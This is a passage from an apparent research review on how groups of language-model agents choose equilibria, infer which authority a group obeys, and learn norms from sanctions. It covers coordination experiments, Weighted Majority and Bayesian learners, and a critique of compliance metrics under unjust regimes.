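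Rules can be stable without being universal, because they have to protect only the people whose help in punishing the group needs. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that their result would allow a system that protects an elite and ignores peasants. Suppose four old families and two new ones share the pond, and the chief declares that draining an old family's water is punishable while draining a new family's water is not. Whoever the thief is, at least three old families remain to shun him, which is enough to deter him. The chief doesn't need the new families' help, so nothing in the model gives him a reason to protect them. The new families could have good reason to call his rule unjust even though it is stable.

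The model has no central enforcer, but it can still apply to a usurper with soldiers, because the soldiers have to decide whether to carry out his orders. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes the same point about modern states, where enforcement fails if police won't arrest and judges won't rule. A usurper may therefore need to give his guards clear, stable and even-handed rules, even if he treats everyone else as he likes.

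The model is best read as an account of authority that also partly explains why authority often comes with features people associate with legitimacy. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay implies that legitimacy requires more, because its definition of a democratic order requires the overarching institution to reflect the equal worth of all members, listen to them and ultimately answer to them. Those conditions come from democratic values and do not follow from the boycott equilibrium.

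### Does the source of a sanctioner's power matter?

The buyers in the model don't care how their institution came to power, but experiments suggest that people do. Much of the evidence comes from public goods games, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. The experimenters typically double the pot and divide it equally among the players. In a group of ten, each coin returns only a fifth of a coin to the person who contributed it, so a selfish player keeps everything, even though the group does best if everyone gives everything.

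Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, ran a version of this game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. In some groups, a lottery chose one player as a monitor with the power to punish. In others, the players elected the monitor by secret ballot, and the monitor had the same powers. A monitor chosen by lottery raised contributions, and an elected one raised them further. Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, report the same pattern for 1,541 farmers in 50 communities. The samples are nearly identical, so both papers probably analyse the same project, and the second should not count as an independent replication.

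The lottery and the ballot gave monitors the same powers but selected different kinds of people. According to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), a short commentary on the experiment, elected monitors were disproportionately male, locally born, educated and well off. The farmers may have been deferring partly to the monitors' existing status. Every player also learns from an election that others support the monitor, which could raise contributions by changing expectations, even if nobody thinks that winning a vote gives the monitor a right to punish.

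Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*, measured acceptance of an authority by how people behaved. In their laboratory game, "citizens" made contributions, and then an "authority" could target one of them for punishment. The others could help or hinder the authority. A newcomer to the usurper's village would want to see something similar, because it distinguishes people who will assist an authority from people who only tolerate it.

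Dickson and colleagues varied how authorities were paid and how clearly citizens could observe their decisions, and both affected the authorities' legitimacy. According to PoliSciData's summary of the study, low transparency reduced support for every type of authority. When transparency was high, citizens regarded authorities on a fixed salary as more legitimate than those who profited from penalties, even after the analysis controlled for material incentives. The review *Punishment* describes a similar result from an experiment in Liberia, in which leaders' punishments raised cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee and could not profit from punishing. These results fit the neutrality that Hadfield and Weingast expect, although people could also value neutrality for its own sake.

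Groups can also create a sanctioner by consent without holding an election. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could transfer their power to punish to someone else. Cooperators who didn't want to punish gave their power to players who did, and these groups sustained cooperation where ordinary peer punishment had failed.

An institution can produce cooperation without its members' consent, and requiring consent can sometimes hinder cooperation. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted participants into cooperative and uncooperative groups by how they had played an earlier game. An imposed institution with heavy punishments achieved high contributions even in the uncooperative groups, but when uncooperative groups had to develop the institution by voting, they failed to reach high levels of cooperation. Legitimacy in the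 descriptive sense can make a sanctioner more effective. But players under the imposed institution obeyed it without being asked to approve it, so an agent that took obedience as proof of acceptance would often be wrong.

### Obeying when nobody is watching

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes an agent's competence from its compliance. It measures competence by results, so a highly competent agent does almost as well as one that already knew how the group's rules and sanctions worked. Compliance needs a different measure because it also covers breaches that go unpunished. The essay calls a competent agent effective and a compliant one trustworthy.

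Its measure of compliance is *sanction regret*, the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond those it would have committed by following the group's equilibrium behaviour, with later acts given less weight. Suppose a newcomer secretly picks bananas after dusk on each of its first three days, which an established grower would never do. If each day has 90% of the weight of the day before, the newcomer's sanction regret is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, even though nobody saw. The newcomer also earned an extra 2 each night, so it looks excellent if judged by results.

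As the essay defines it, the measure counts acts without weighing their seriousness, so stealing a banana on three occasions counts as worse than burning down one house. It also cannot distinguish an agent that accepts the rules from one that wrongly believes someone is always watching, because both would have low sanction regret until the second agent discovered its mistake.

The essay says that sanction regret "loosely captures" Adam Smith's impartial spectator, the imagined observer whose judgement a moral person tries to satisfy. But Smith's moral person tries to avoid deserving blame, and a whole society can be wrong about what deserves it. Smith himself condemned the ancient Greek custom of abandoning newborn children, although he knew respected philosophers had defended it. Sanction regret takes the group's classification as the standard, so it can't capture such errors, and a Greek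 parent who followed the custom would score perfectly.

### The unjust regime

Suppose a regime orders its subjects to report anyone who shelters a persecuted minority, and reliably punishes those who don't. A normatively competent agent would work out the rule, predict the punishment and report its neighbours. A compliant agent would be worse, because it would report people even when the regime would never find out, whereas a merely competent one might keep quiet when it was safe to do so. If the agent also joined in punishing others, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends, it would become one of the regime's enforcers.

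The essay offers a partial defence, since it is about democracies and calls for agents to follow "appropriate" institutions and respond to "fair" punishment. It also praises citizens who refuse to follow government decrees that exceed legal limits, such as a demand that private employers dismiss people who oppose those decrees. An agent that knew the constitution ranked above the decree could refuse out of deference to the constitution. The abilities the essay lists include telling deliberate deviations, meant to contest a rule, from accidental misalignment, so it allows for some disobedience.

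That defence works when an official breaks the rules of a just system. It fails when the highest institution is itself unjust, because there is no higher institution to appeal to. The moral argument depends on the words "appropriate" and "fair", but nothing in the formal definitions of competence and sanction regret corresponds to them.

The objection is much stronger against compliance than against competence, because disobedience can also require normative competence. Someone who hides refugees has to know what the police look for, which neighbours will talk and which excuses an official will accept. An agent without this competence would be bad at protecting people, and so no safer for them.

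An agent therefore needs a separate standard for deciding whether to support the institution it has identified. Raz's test could supply part of that standard, as could limits that developers build in during training. Either would bring back some of the difficulty that made relying on local institutions attractive, because the agent or its developers would have to judge which rules deserve support and could reject a just rule by mistake.

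Supporting the wrong institution could also do more harm than one agent's bad conduct. Rulers who depend on voluntary punishment have to keep the support of the people who do the punishing, which limits how badly they can treat those people. If agents would punish on behalf of any institution that reliably commanded obedience, a ruler could use them in place of people who were reluctant to punish, and would no longer need those people's support. In the village by the pond, even the old families would lose their influence over the chief.

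## How do language models choose among equilibria when no institution guides them?

To measure an institution's effect, researchers need to know how often the same agents coordinate without one, and which equilibrium they reach. Suppose five copies of one language model run a village without a chief, and all five pick apples on the first morning. If a chief had announced apples that day, his announcement would have seemed to be the cause.

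### Ten rounds with the same partner

Much of the later work builds on *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), in which five models played 1,224 games of ten rounds each, against one another and against copies of themselves. GPT-4, the strongest of the five, did well in prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. GPT-4 succeeded by being unforgiving. When a partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again.

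GPT-4 did worse in Battle of the Sexes, the game that Ruth and Tom play. When the players match, the one who prefers the chosen option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. When they don't match, neither gets anything. People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns, so GPT-4's partner was programmed to alternate, starting with the option GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it matched its partner in only half of the ten rounds and scored 50 points, when taking turns would have given it 85.

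GPT-4 failed to coordinate even though it could predict the other player's move. Akata and colleagues found that it coordinated better, including with human partners, when they asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. A newcomer with this weakness could know that the growers follow chief A and still pick bananas.

The study's overall scores are a poor guide to coordination. Each score is a model's earnings divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted entirely for its benefit. GPT-4 scored 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family and 0.80 in the family that includes Battle of the Sexes, but even perfect turn-taking in the game above would score only 0.85. The failure to match an alternating partner is much clearer evidence about coordination.

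These models are also old. The first version of the paper came out in May 2023, and the other four models were Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two predecessors of GPT-4. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested later models on a repeated Battle of the Sexes and found large differences. By the last rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. The weakness therefore depends on the model, and results from one model are a poor guide to how another will behave.

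Letting the agents talk may not solve the problem. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that messages between agents improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma but tended to reduce it in Battle of the Sexes. The second result is less certain, because that game had a third as many runs and its results varied widely across models and languages. If it holds up, conversation cannot replace an institution such as a chief when two agents prefer different equilibria.

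### One round, with no history and no messages

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran about 53,000 one-round games, so agents could not learn from each other through repeated play. In each game, independent copies of the same model chose at the same time, without communicating. Each agent knew that its counterparts ran the same model. The 13 models tested were two commercial ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 smaller models with openly available weights.

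The researchers scored each result against an equilibrium that the players could reach without any shared signal. If a is the players' combined payoff, N the combined payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, O the best possible combined payoff and W the worst, the score is

(a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) if it is less.

Sinishaw and colleagues use a game with the same payoffs as Ruth and Tom's to illustrate the problem. In that game, a score of 0.5 would mean a combined payoff of 3.7, halfway between the random equilibrium's 2.4 and the 5 from a match. The growers would reach it by matching on 74% of days.

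Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but only between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, including Battle of the Sexes. The smaller models did well in some games and very badly in others. Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in two games that reward joint effort, but below −0.5 in games where the players gain by choosing different actions. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in Battle of the Sexes, which means the players almost never matched.

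Sinishaw and colleagues' explanation is that copies of a model tend to reason in the same way, which helps when players need to do the same thing but hurts when they need to take different roles. Battle of the Sexes partly requires different roles, even though the players want to match, because one has to insist while the other yields. If Ruth and Tom both hold out for their favourite crop, or both give way, they pick different crops. Two copies of a model have no obvious way to decide who should yield, but a chief's coin would settle it by naming a crop.

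Larger groups did worse. When two teams of two or three agents played games with three actions, most of the smaller models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. The researchers left the two commercial models out of the team games to save money, so the results don't show how the strongest coordinators would have done in a group the size of the village.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) also attributes a failure to coordinate to similar reasoning among agents. In its game, three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that can serve only one or two of them. Groups of larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time, and groups of smaller models 53.8%. If three agents each independently chose with probability 1/3 to use a resource that serves one, they would overload it only 25.9% of the time.

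That comparison makes the agents look worse than they were. The game rewarded an agent for staying away from an overloaded resource, not for preventing the overload. With three agents and room for one, each selfish player goes half the time in the random equilibrium, so the resource is overloaded half the time. Much of the overload could therefore come from the payoffs. Mori and Johnson also acknowledge that they did not fully control the comparison between larger and smaller models.

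### Three reasons why two models might agree

Two agents might both choose apples because training gave them the same habit, because the word "apples" stands out to both of them, or because each has worked out what the other is likely to do. These explanations overlap, since training also affects what stands out to a model, but they predict different results. Agents that share a habit should agree just as often when nobody has asked them to match. Agreement based on a label should change when the label or its place in the list changes. An agent that reasons about its partner should choose differently once it learns that the partner is a different kind of agent.

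In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for separating them. They gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. Some instructions told the player to pick an answer, others to guess what a partner would pick, and others to coordinate with the partner. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. With four options, random guessing scores about 1 and complete agreement scores 4.

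When told only to pick an answer, the models in the main analysis agreed with one another more than people did. The gap shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate, and on the Nottingham questions people clearly agreed more than the models did. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared habits. People gave more varied answers when they were free to choose anything and converged when they had a reason to.

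Aharon and colleagues varied how long two models reasoned before answering and found no reliable improvement with more reasoning. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list, which doesn't help two agents coordinate if they see the options in different orders. When the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models improved and matched or beat people in both cities. Asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect, although in theory a player looking for a focal point needs that option.

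The agents coordinated more easily when the situation gave the players different roles. In another of Aharon and colleagues' tests, two players looked at a board with discs on it and separately said who should get each one. The chosen player received the disc's value if they agreed, and both players lost 20% of that value if they disagreed. GPT-oss-120B, playing against recorded human choices, performed much like a strategy that gives every disc to the nearer player. Players could use distance to decide who should insist and who should yield, but Battle of the Sexes has no such cue. An experimenter who puts chief A's stall next to the apple trees could accidentally create a similar cue and mistake its effect for the chief's influence.

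### Reports from the other players

Agents can also choose an equilibrium based on what others say they are doing. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in a Stag Hunt when some of the reports are wrong. Hunting stag yields 4 if enough players do it (at least three of five in the main setting) and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always yields 2. "Everyone hunts stag" and "everyone hunts hare" are both equilibria, and the first is better for everybody.

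Seven models played, always in groups of the same model. The agents chose in turn, and each saw the reports of those before it. The researchers secretly designated some agents as corrupted. The program switched these agents' choices from stag to hare, or from hare to stag, before anyone else saw them, and the switched choices counted towards the result.

The share of hunts that succeeded fell from 97.2% with one corrupted agent out of five to 12.3% with four. Most of this fall happened because the program changed the agents' choices, not because the agents lost trust in each other. With four corrupted agents, the original choices would still have produced a successful hunt 77.8% of the time. But if all five agents choose stag and the program changes four of those choices, only one stag hunter is left and the hunt fails whatever the agents believe.

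The remaining effect shows that the agents paid attention to the reports. Under the study's payoffs, an agent should hunt stag if it sees at least a 50% chance that two or more of the other four will join in, which requires each of them to join with a probability of about 39% or more. Across all settings, a rule that compared the share of stag reports so far with the relevant cutoff matched the agents' choices on 83% of turns. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with the rule matching its choices on about 62% of turns.

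The agents were also slow to give up hunting stag. In one of the study's payoff comparisons, honest agents averaged 1.44 a turn at the highest level of corruption, although hunting hare would have guaranteed them 2. The games lasted no more than four rounds, so the agents had little time to discover that the reports didn't match the results. They may also have persisted because the prompt told them to help the group reach the best equilibrium. That instruction favours stag, so we can't tell from the experiment which equilibrium the models would choose by themselves. The experiment also had no five-agent groups without corruption for comparison.

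### Conventions without a chief

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, showed that groups of language-model agents can settle on a rule through many small encounters, without public reports or a leader. In each step of their game, two agents chosen at random from a group of 24 each named a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, and its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a larger group.

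Populations of three of the four models agreed on a single letter by the fifteenth round. Llama 2 70B, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement in about as many rounds.

The letters should all have been equally likely to win, but some won far more often. In some cases, individual agents preferred those letters from the start. Given the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A. But Ashery and colleagues also found that populations favoured some letters even when individual agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time on its first move, which is not statistically different from chance. The bias appeared once the agents had memories. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of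 the time. Differences like this made M more likely to win later encounters, and the population tended to settle on it.

Testing a single agent before the experiment would miss this bias. If the authoritative chief in a simulated village recommended the crop that such a population drifts towards anyway, the agents would seem to obey him even if they were ignoring him. Experimenters can guard against this by running the village without a chief and by having the chief recommend each crop in turn.

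A few agents that never change their choice can also overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues started with populations that had all settled on one letter, then added agents that always named the other. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for Llama 2 70B. Earlier experiments with people had put the threshold at about 25%. The share also depended on the letter, since favoured letters were harder to replace. Llama 3.1 70B populations abandoned the less favoured letter even without the added agents. The figures for different models are not strictly comparable, because Llama 3 70B had a shorter memory and a different test for its threshold.

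The stubborn agents had no authority and announced nothing, so a newcomer who saw the village switch from apples to bananas couldn't conclude that a chief had ordered it. The naming game also leaves out the hardest part of the problem of rules, because nobody gains by naming a different letter from everyone else. The pond thief does gain by draining the water, and conventions like these don't show that agents would punish him.

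### Copies and strangers

Sinishaw and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Ashery and colleagues all used groups in which every agent ran the same model. Agreement within such a group is weak evidence of how well different models would coordinate. Suppose that, out of habit, one model picks apples over bananas 90% of the time and another picks bananas over apples 90% of the time. Two copies of either model would match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but one of each would match only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, compared with 50% if both chose by coin toss.

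The studies suggest this is a practical problem. The letters that populations favoured in the naming game differed from model to model, and Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agreed with each other substantially more. Mixing models could also help when agents need different roles, because two different models might be less likely to make the same choice, although none of these experiments shows that they would take the right roles.

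A mixed group should also benefit most from an institution, because its members share fewer habits. A chief can add at most 18 percentage points among copies that already match 82% of the time, but could add up to 82 points in the mixed pair. An experiment that used only copies could therefore make a useful chief seem almost unnecessary.

### Building the choice into the system

Developers who control all the agents can try to determine the equilibrium in advance. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that teams of language-model agents are unstable because nothing determines which of several workable ways of cooperating they will use. For example, one agent may divide a problem into parts while another expects a debate. The paper's method changes the agents' objective so that, under certain conditions, only one equilibrium remains.

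It does this by rewarding each agent for keeping some randomness in its choices. The amount is set by a "temperature", which can differ between agents and situations. In the simplest version, an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's expected payoff and T is the temperature. At a low temperature, the agent nearly always chooses the best option, and several equilibria can persist. At a high temperature, it responds less to what the others do, so the agents no longer reinforce one another's choices enough to sustain more than one equilibrium.

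A unique equilibrium need not be a good one. If Ruth and Tom both have a temperature of 1.5, the two good outcomes are no longer equilibria. In the only equilibrium left, Ruth picks apples about 55% of the time and Tom about 45%, so they match on slightly fewer than half the days. This is less of a worry for *DICE*, which mostly deals with agents working together on a task and can give them different temperatures. Xie and colleagues say that their condition for uniqueness can be too strict for systems of this size, and treat it mainly as a design principle.

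The method has two versions. One learns which prompts to give the language models without changing them, and the other fine-tunes the models. Across six sets of reasoning and planning problems, the first improved on comparable methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points and the second by 8.5. But neither would help the newcomer, which joins a group of agents that somebody else built and has to infer from its surroundings which equilibrium the group has chosen.

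Duffy and Feltovich gave people correlated-equilibrium recommendations that they were free to follow or ignore, but none of these experiments did the same with language-model agents. Sinishaw and colleagues mention correlated equilibrium only to make clear that their agents had no shared signal. A simple, direct test would be to tell two agents the odds behind a chief's coin, announce the result before each round of Battle of the Sexes, and compare how often the same pair matches with and without the coin.

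## How can an agent work out which institution a group obeys?

Two agents with only one chief can follow his coin without asking whether he is the right chief. A newcomer to a village with two chiefs must first work out which one the growers obey, and it can learn this only from their behaviour. A record of that behaviour may not be enough. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), newcomers given only a memory of past debates largely failed to follow the group's norm. Several researchers have therefore given the agent a separate component for inferring which institution the group obeys.

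### From a candidate action to a choice

A normative module is a part added to a language-model agent that infers a group's rules or rule-giver before the agent acts. The one that Sarkar and colleagues designed looks for the institution that best predicts the community's criticism. It works in five steps:

1. The language model proposes a candidate action, such as picking bananas.
2. The module asks the model whether the community would criticise that action.
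3. It asks the same question about each institution: would chief A criticise it, and would chief B?
4. It raises or lowers a weight for each institution according to how well that institution's answers match the community's.
5. The agent chooses an action, taking into account the criticism that the more trusted institutions lead it to expect.

The fourth step uses the Weighted Majority Algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994 to combine predictions from sources of unknown quality. Sarkar and colleagues don't give the starting weights or the size of the adjustment. Commonly, every source starts with a weight of 1, which is halved each time that source predicts wrongly.

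Suppose chief A announces apples, chief B announces bananas, and the model proposes bananas because they are worth more. A's announcement implies that the growers will object to bananas, and B's implies that they won't. Both chiefs start with a weight of 1, so the vote is a tie. The newcomer tries bananas, all five growers scold it, and B's weight falls to 1/2. The next day A outvotes B, the newcomer picks apples, and nobody complains. B's announcement implied that the growers would object to apples, so B's weight falls to 1/4. The third day goes the same way, which leaves A's weight at 1 and B's at 1/8.

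A simple vote ignores how much the newcomer would lose by each mistake. In this village bananas bring 12, or 7 if the growers object, and apples bring 10, or 5 if they object. Apples are the better choice only if the newcomer is at least 70% sure that the growers follow A. If it treats the weights as odds, it is only 67% sure after one scolding, so it should pick bananas again and take a second scolding. Sarkar and colleagues say that their agent chooses actions by how much it expects to lose from sanctions, which suggests something closer to this calculation than to a vote, but they give no formula.

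As Sarkar and colleagues describe the module, the agent learns the weights from its answers to the queries, and the language model also supplies the answer about the community. If the model was trained on many stories in which villagers scold people who defy a chief, it may predict criticism for defying a chief whom these villagers ignore. The weights would then reflect those stories rather than the villagers' behaviour. They are reliable only if the model bases its answer on the criticism the agent has actually observed.

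### A limit on the number of mistakes

With accurate feedback, the halving rule guarantees that the newcomer won't make many more mistakes than the best institution does. Let n be the number of institutions, m the number of wrong predictions the best one makes, and M the number the newcomer makes by following the weighted vote. The weights add up to n at the start. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total is therefore at most n(3/4)^M. The best institution's weight is (1/2)^m, which cannot be more than the total, so

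(1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M, and therefore M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

If there are five institutions and one of them is never wrong, the limit is 2.41 × 2.32 ≈ 5.6, so the newcomer makes at most 5 mistakes, however long it stays. With a hundred institutions it makes at most 16, so the limit rises slowly as candidates are added.

A newcomer who knew that one of the five institutions was never wrong could do better by dropping each institution at its first error. Each of the newcomer's mistakes would then eliminate at least half of the remaining institutions, so there could be at most 2. But this method would permanently discard the right chief if the growers forgot to scold someone even once, a lapse the halving rule allows for.

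The guarantee weakens quickly as lapses become common. If the best of five chiefs predicts the growers' reactions wrongly on 20 days out of 100, the limit is 53 mistakes, no better than tossing a coin. The newcomer may do much better in practice, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Cutting weights by a tenth instead of a half changes the limit for five chiefs to about 2.05m + 31, which is lower only if the best chief makes at least 73 errors. The smaller cut therefore suits a long stay in a village with erratic critics, but is a poor choice for someone who has just arrived.

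### What if the growers obey neither chief?

Suppose the growers ignore both chiefs, pick plums, and scold anyone who doesn't. Both announcements are wrong every day, and after ten days each chief has a weight of 1/1,024. The vote between them is as close as it was on the first morning, because it depends only on the ratio of the weights. The weighting scheme doesn't represent the possibility that no institution is authoritative.

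A lone chief is an even harder case, because he wins any vote among institutions by default. Sarkar and colleagues' agent still learned to ignore a lone chief when enough of its neighbours ignored him, so the module must have some way to overrule that result. The query about the community could provide one, but Sarkar and colleagues don't explain how the agent combines the two kinds of answer when they conflict.

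A Bayesian learner can treat "neither" as a third hypothesis. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the chance of seeing the latest evidence if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In a simple example, the three hypotheses start out equally likely, and an observation that fits A, such as a scolding for bananas on a day when A announced apples, has a probability of 0.9 if the growers follow A, 0.1 if they follow B, and 0.5 if they follow neither.

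| The growers follow | At the start | After one observation that fits A | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief A | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Chief B | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The figures in the last column are 0.9³ = 0.729, 0.1³ = 0.001 and 0.5³ = 0.125, each divided by their sum, 0.855. The learner has practically ruled out B, but it still assigns a 15% chance to A's announcements and the growers' scoldings having matched by luck. It needs six such observations in total to be more than 95% sure of A.

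A designer could apply this idea to Weighted Majority by adding an imaginary institution called "nobody" and cutting its weight by a quarter every round, whatever happens. That cut is midway between the penalties for a correct prediction (nothing) and a wrong one (half). After three rounds in which A predicted correctly and B did not, the weights would be 1 for A, 1/8 for B and 0.42 for "nobody". In the plum village, both chiefs would have a weight of 1/8, so "nobody" would have the largest weight. In the long run, a chief would have to be right about 59% of the time to outweigh "nobody".

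Either method still needs a definition of how growers behave when they follow neither chief. Using 0.5 means assuming that they would scold apple pickers and banana pickers equally often. But if the growers have always picked apples and dislike change, they will scold banana pickers as reliably as A's followers would on days when A announces apples. The agent can't tell this habit from obedience to A until A announces bananas, however many apple days it sees first. If the growers then scold apple pickers, the odds that they follow A rather than habit rise ninefold, assuming that they would do this nine times in ten if they followed A and once in ten if they followed habit. Days on which both chiefs name the same crop also don't help the agent tell which chief the growers follow.

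### Learning from a public record of punishment

An agent could also ignore the chiefs and learn directly which acts the group punishes. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that do this. These agents, which are not language models, learn by trial and error to collect rewards in a simulated world where they can punish one another with a zapping beam.

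All the agents share a record of every time one agent was close enough to zap another. The record shows what the first agent could see and whether it zapped. Not zapping counts as approval. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that the group would punish what the agent sees. The training penalty is −log(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gave to what happened. If the classifier gave a zap a 90% chance, the penalty is 0.11 when the zap happens and 2.30 when it doesn't.

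The agents also need a motive to punish. They receive a small internal reward for zapping when the classifier estimates at least a 50% chance of group disapproval, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for zapping otherwise. This makes each agent join in the punishments it has learned to expect.

In one test, agents planted berries of three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. Groups with classifiers were more likely to converge on one colour, and they earned more even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. Some converged on blue, which nobody preferred, because chance patterns in the early punishments were enough to start a rule that the classifiers then reinforced.

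A newcomer using this method learns that the group punishes banana picking, not that it punishes whatever chief A forbids. When A forbids a different crop, the classifier's predictions become wrong. A designer could add the morning's announcements to the classifier's inputs so that it could learn to rely on A's, but the agents in these experiments had no institutions to observe.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When they let the learning continue in their other game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that agents may have gone on punishing cooperative behaviour by accident, which trained the classifiers to recommend punishing it. Or the classifiers may have forgotten the rule once everyone obeyed it, because their training data no longer included any breaches. Freezing a classifier prevents both problems,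 but also stops it from adapting if the rule changes.

### Treating obedience as evidence

In an orderly group, an agent sees few punishments but a lot of obedience, which it can also learn from. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a learner that can use both compliance and violation as evidence. It assumes that everyone else follows a shared set of rules while pursuing their own interests. If people keep passing up something they would normally want, a rule is a likely explanation.

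The learner considers possible prohibitions, such as not entering another agent's territory to take apples, and obligations, such as cleaning a polluted river within 20 steps. Its new belief in a set of rules is proportional to its old belief multiplied by the probability that everyone would have acted as they did if they all knew those rules.

Suppose the newcomer starts 1% confident that the village forbids bananas. Growers who are free to choose would pick the more valuable bananas 80% of the time, and growers under the rule would pick them 5% of the time. A grower is therefore 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely to pick apples under the rule. If five growers independently pick apples, that result is 4.75⁵, or about 2,400, times as likely under the rule, and the newcomer becomes 96% confident without seeing anyone scolded.

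That result depends heavily on the 80%. If the apples were ripe and the bananas green, the newcomer would learn nothing from the same five choices. It can notice people giving up what they want only if it already knows what they want, but it can learn from a scolding without knowing this.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their method needs orders of magnitude less experience than trial-and-error learning from sanctions. Part of this advantage comes from the designers, who give the learner a list of possible rules and a reasonably accurate model of its world, so it has much less to discover. The list can't be too long, because even twenty possible rules make over a million possible sets. The method therefore approximates the calculation.

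The example rules concern apples, territory and a river, and none mentions a chief. The same calculation would work for an institution if a designer added "pick only what chief A names" and "pick only what chief B names" to the list. The newcomer would then test obedience to A like any other rule.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that their learner's central assumption, that the people it watches know the rules, can be false because those people may also be learning. If two newcomers arrive together and each takes the other for an established grower, each will treat the other's guesses as evidence of the rules. In their simulations, groups of learners with different initial beliefs did settle on shared rules in roughly this way. This helps a group that needs a rule, but it misleads a newcomer who is trying to find out which rule the group already had.

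### Criticism that the newcomer never sees

Most criticism happens out of a newcomer's sight. Suppose the growers follow A and scold banana pickers nine times out of ten, but the newcomer witnesses only a fifth of all scoldings. Out of ten people who pick bananas, it will see about two scolded and eight apparently not. A Weighted Majority learner that treats silence as approval would count about eight errors against A and two against B, and so end up following B, which nobody obeys.

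A Bayesian learner that accounts for how little it sees would reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. It would expect silence 82% of the time if the growers follow A and 98% of the time if they follow B, so each silence favours B only slightly. Each visible scolding favours A by 9 to 1. Two scoldings and eight silences favour A by about 19 to 1. But the learner needs a reasonable estimate of how many scoldings it misses, and a newcomer may have no way to get one.

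Vinitsky and colleagues tested a version of this problem by training each classifier only on the punishments its own agent had observed. These groups earned more than groups without classifiers, but less than groups with the public record. Each agent had fewer examples to learn from, which may have made its classifier less accurate.

An agent new to a group needs less evidence if it uses that evidence to choose among institutions instead of learning each rule separately. In a village with 600 unrelated rules, an agent that learned each rule from a punishment would need to see at least 600 punishments. If five candidate institutions each announced a complete set of rules, and one set always matched the growers' behaviour, an agent choosing among them would make at most 5 mistakes before its predictions were always right. This advantage disappears if the rules come from custom and no institution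 announces them.

### When the growers switch chiefs

A newcomer that trusts A can follow him from apples to bananas in a single morning. But if the growers abandon A for B, that trust makes the newcomer slower to follow B.

Suppose A has been right and B wrong on each of the past 100 days, so halving has reduced B's weight to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the growers then switch to B, A's weight starts to halve, but it takes another 100 days to fall to B's level, and the newcomer follows the wrong chief throughout. The limit on mistakes doesn't prevent this, because by then each chief has been wrong 100 times and the limit has risen accordingly. A simple fix is to keep every weight at or above an eighth of the largest one. The two weights would then be equal three days after the switch.

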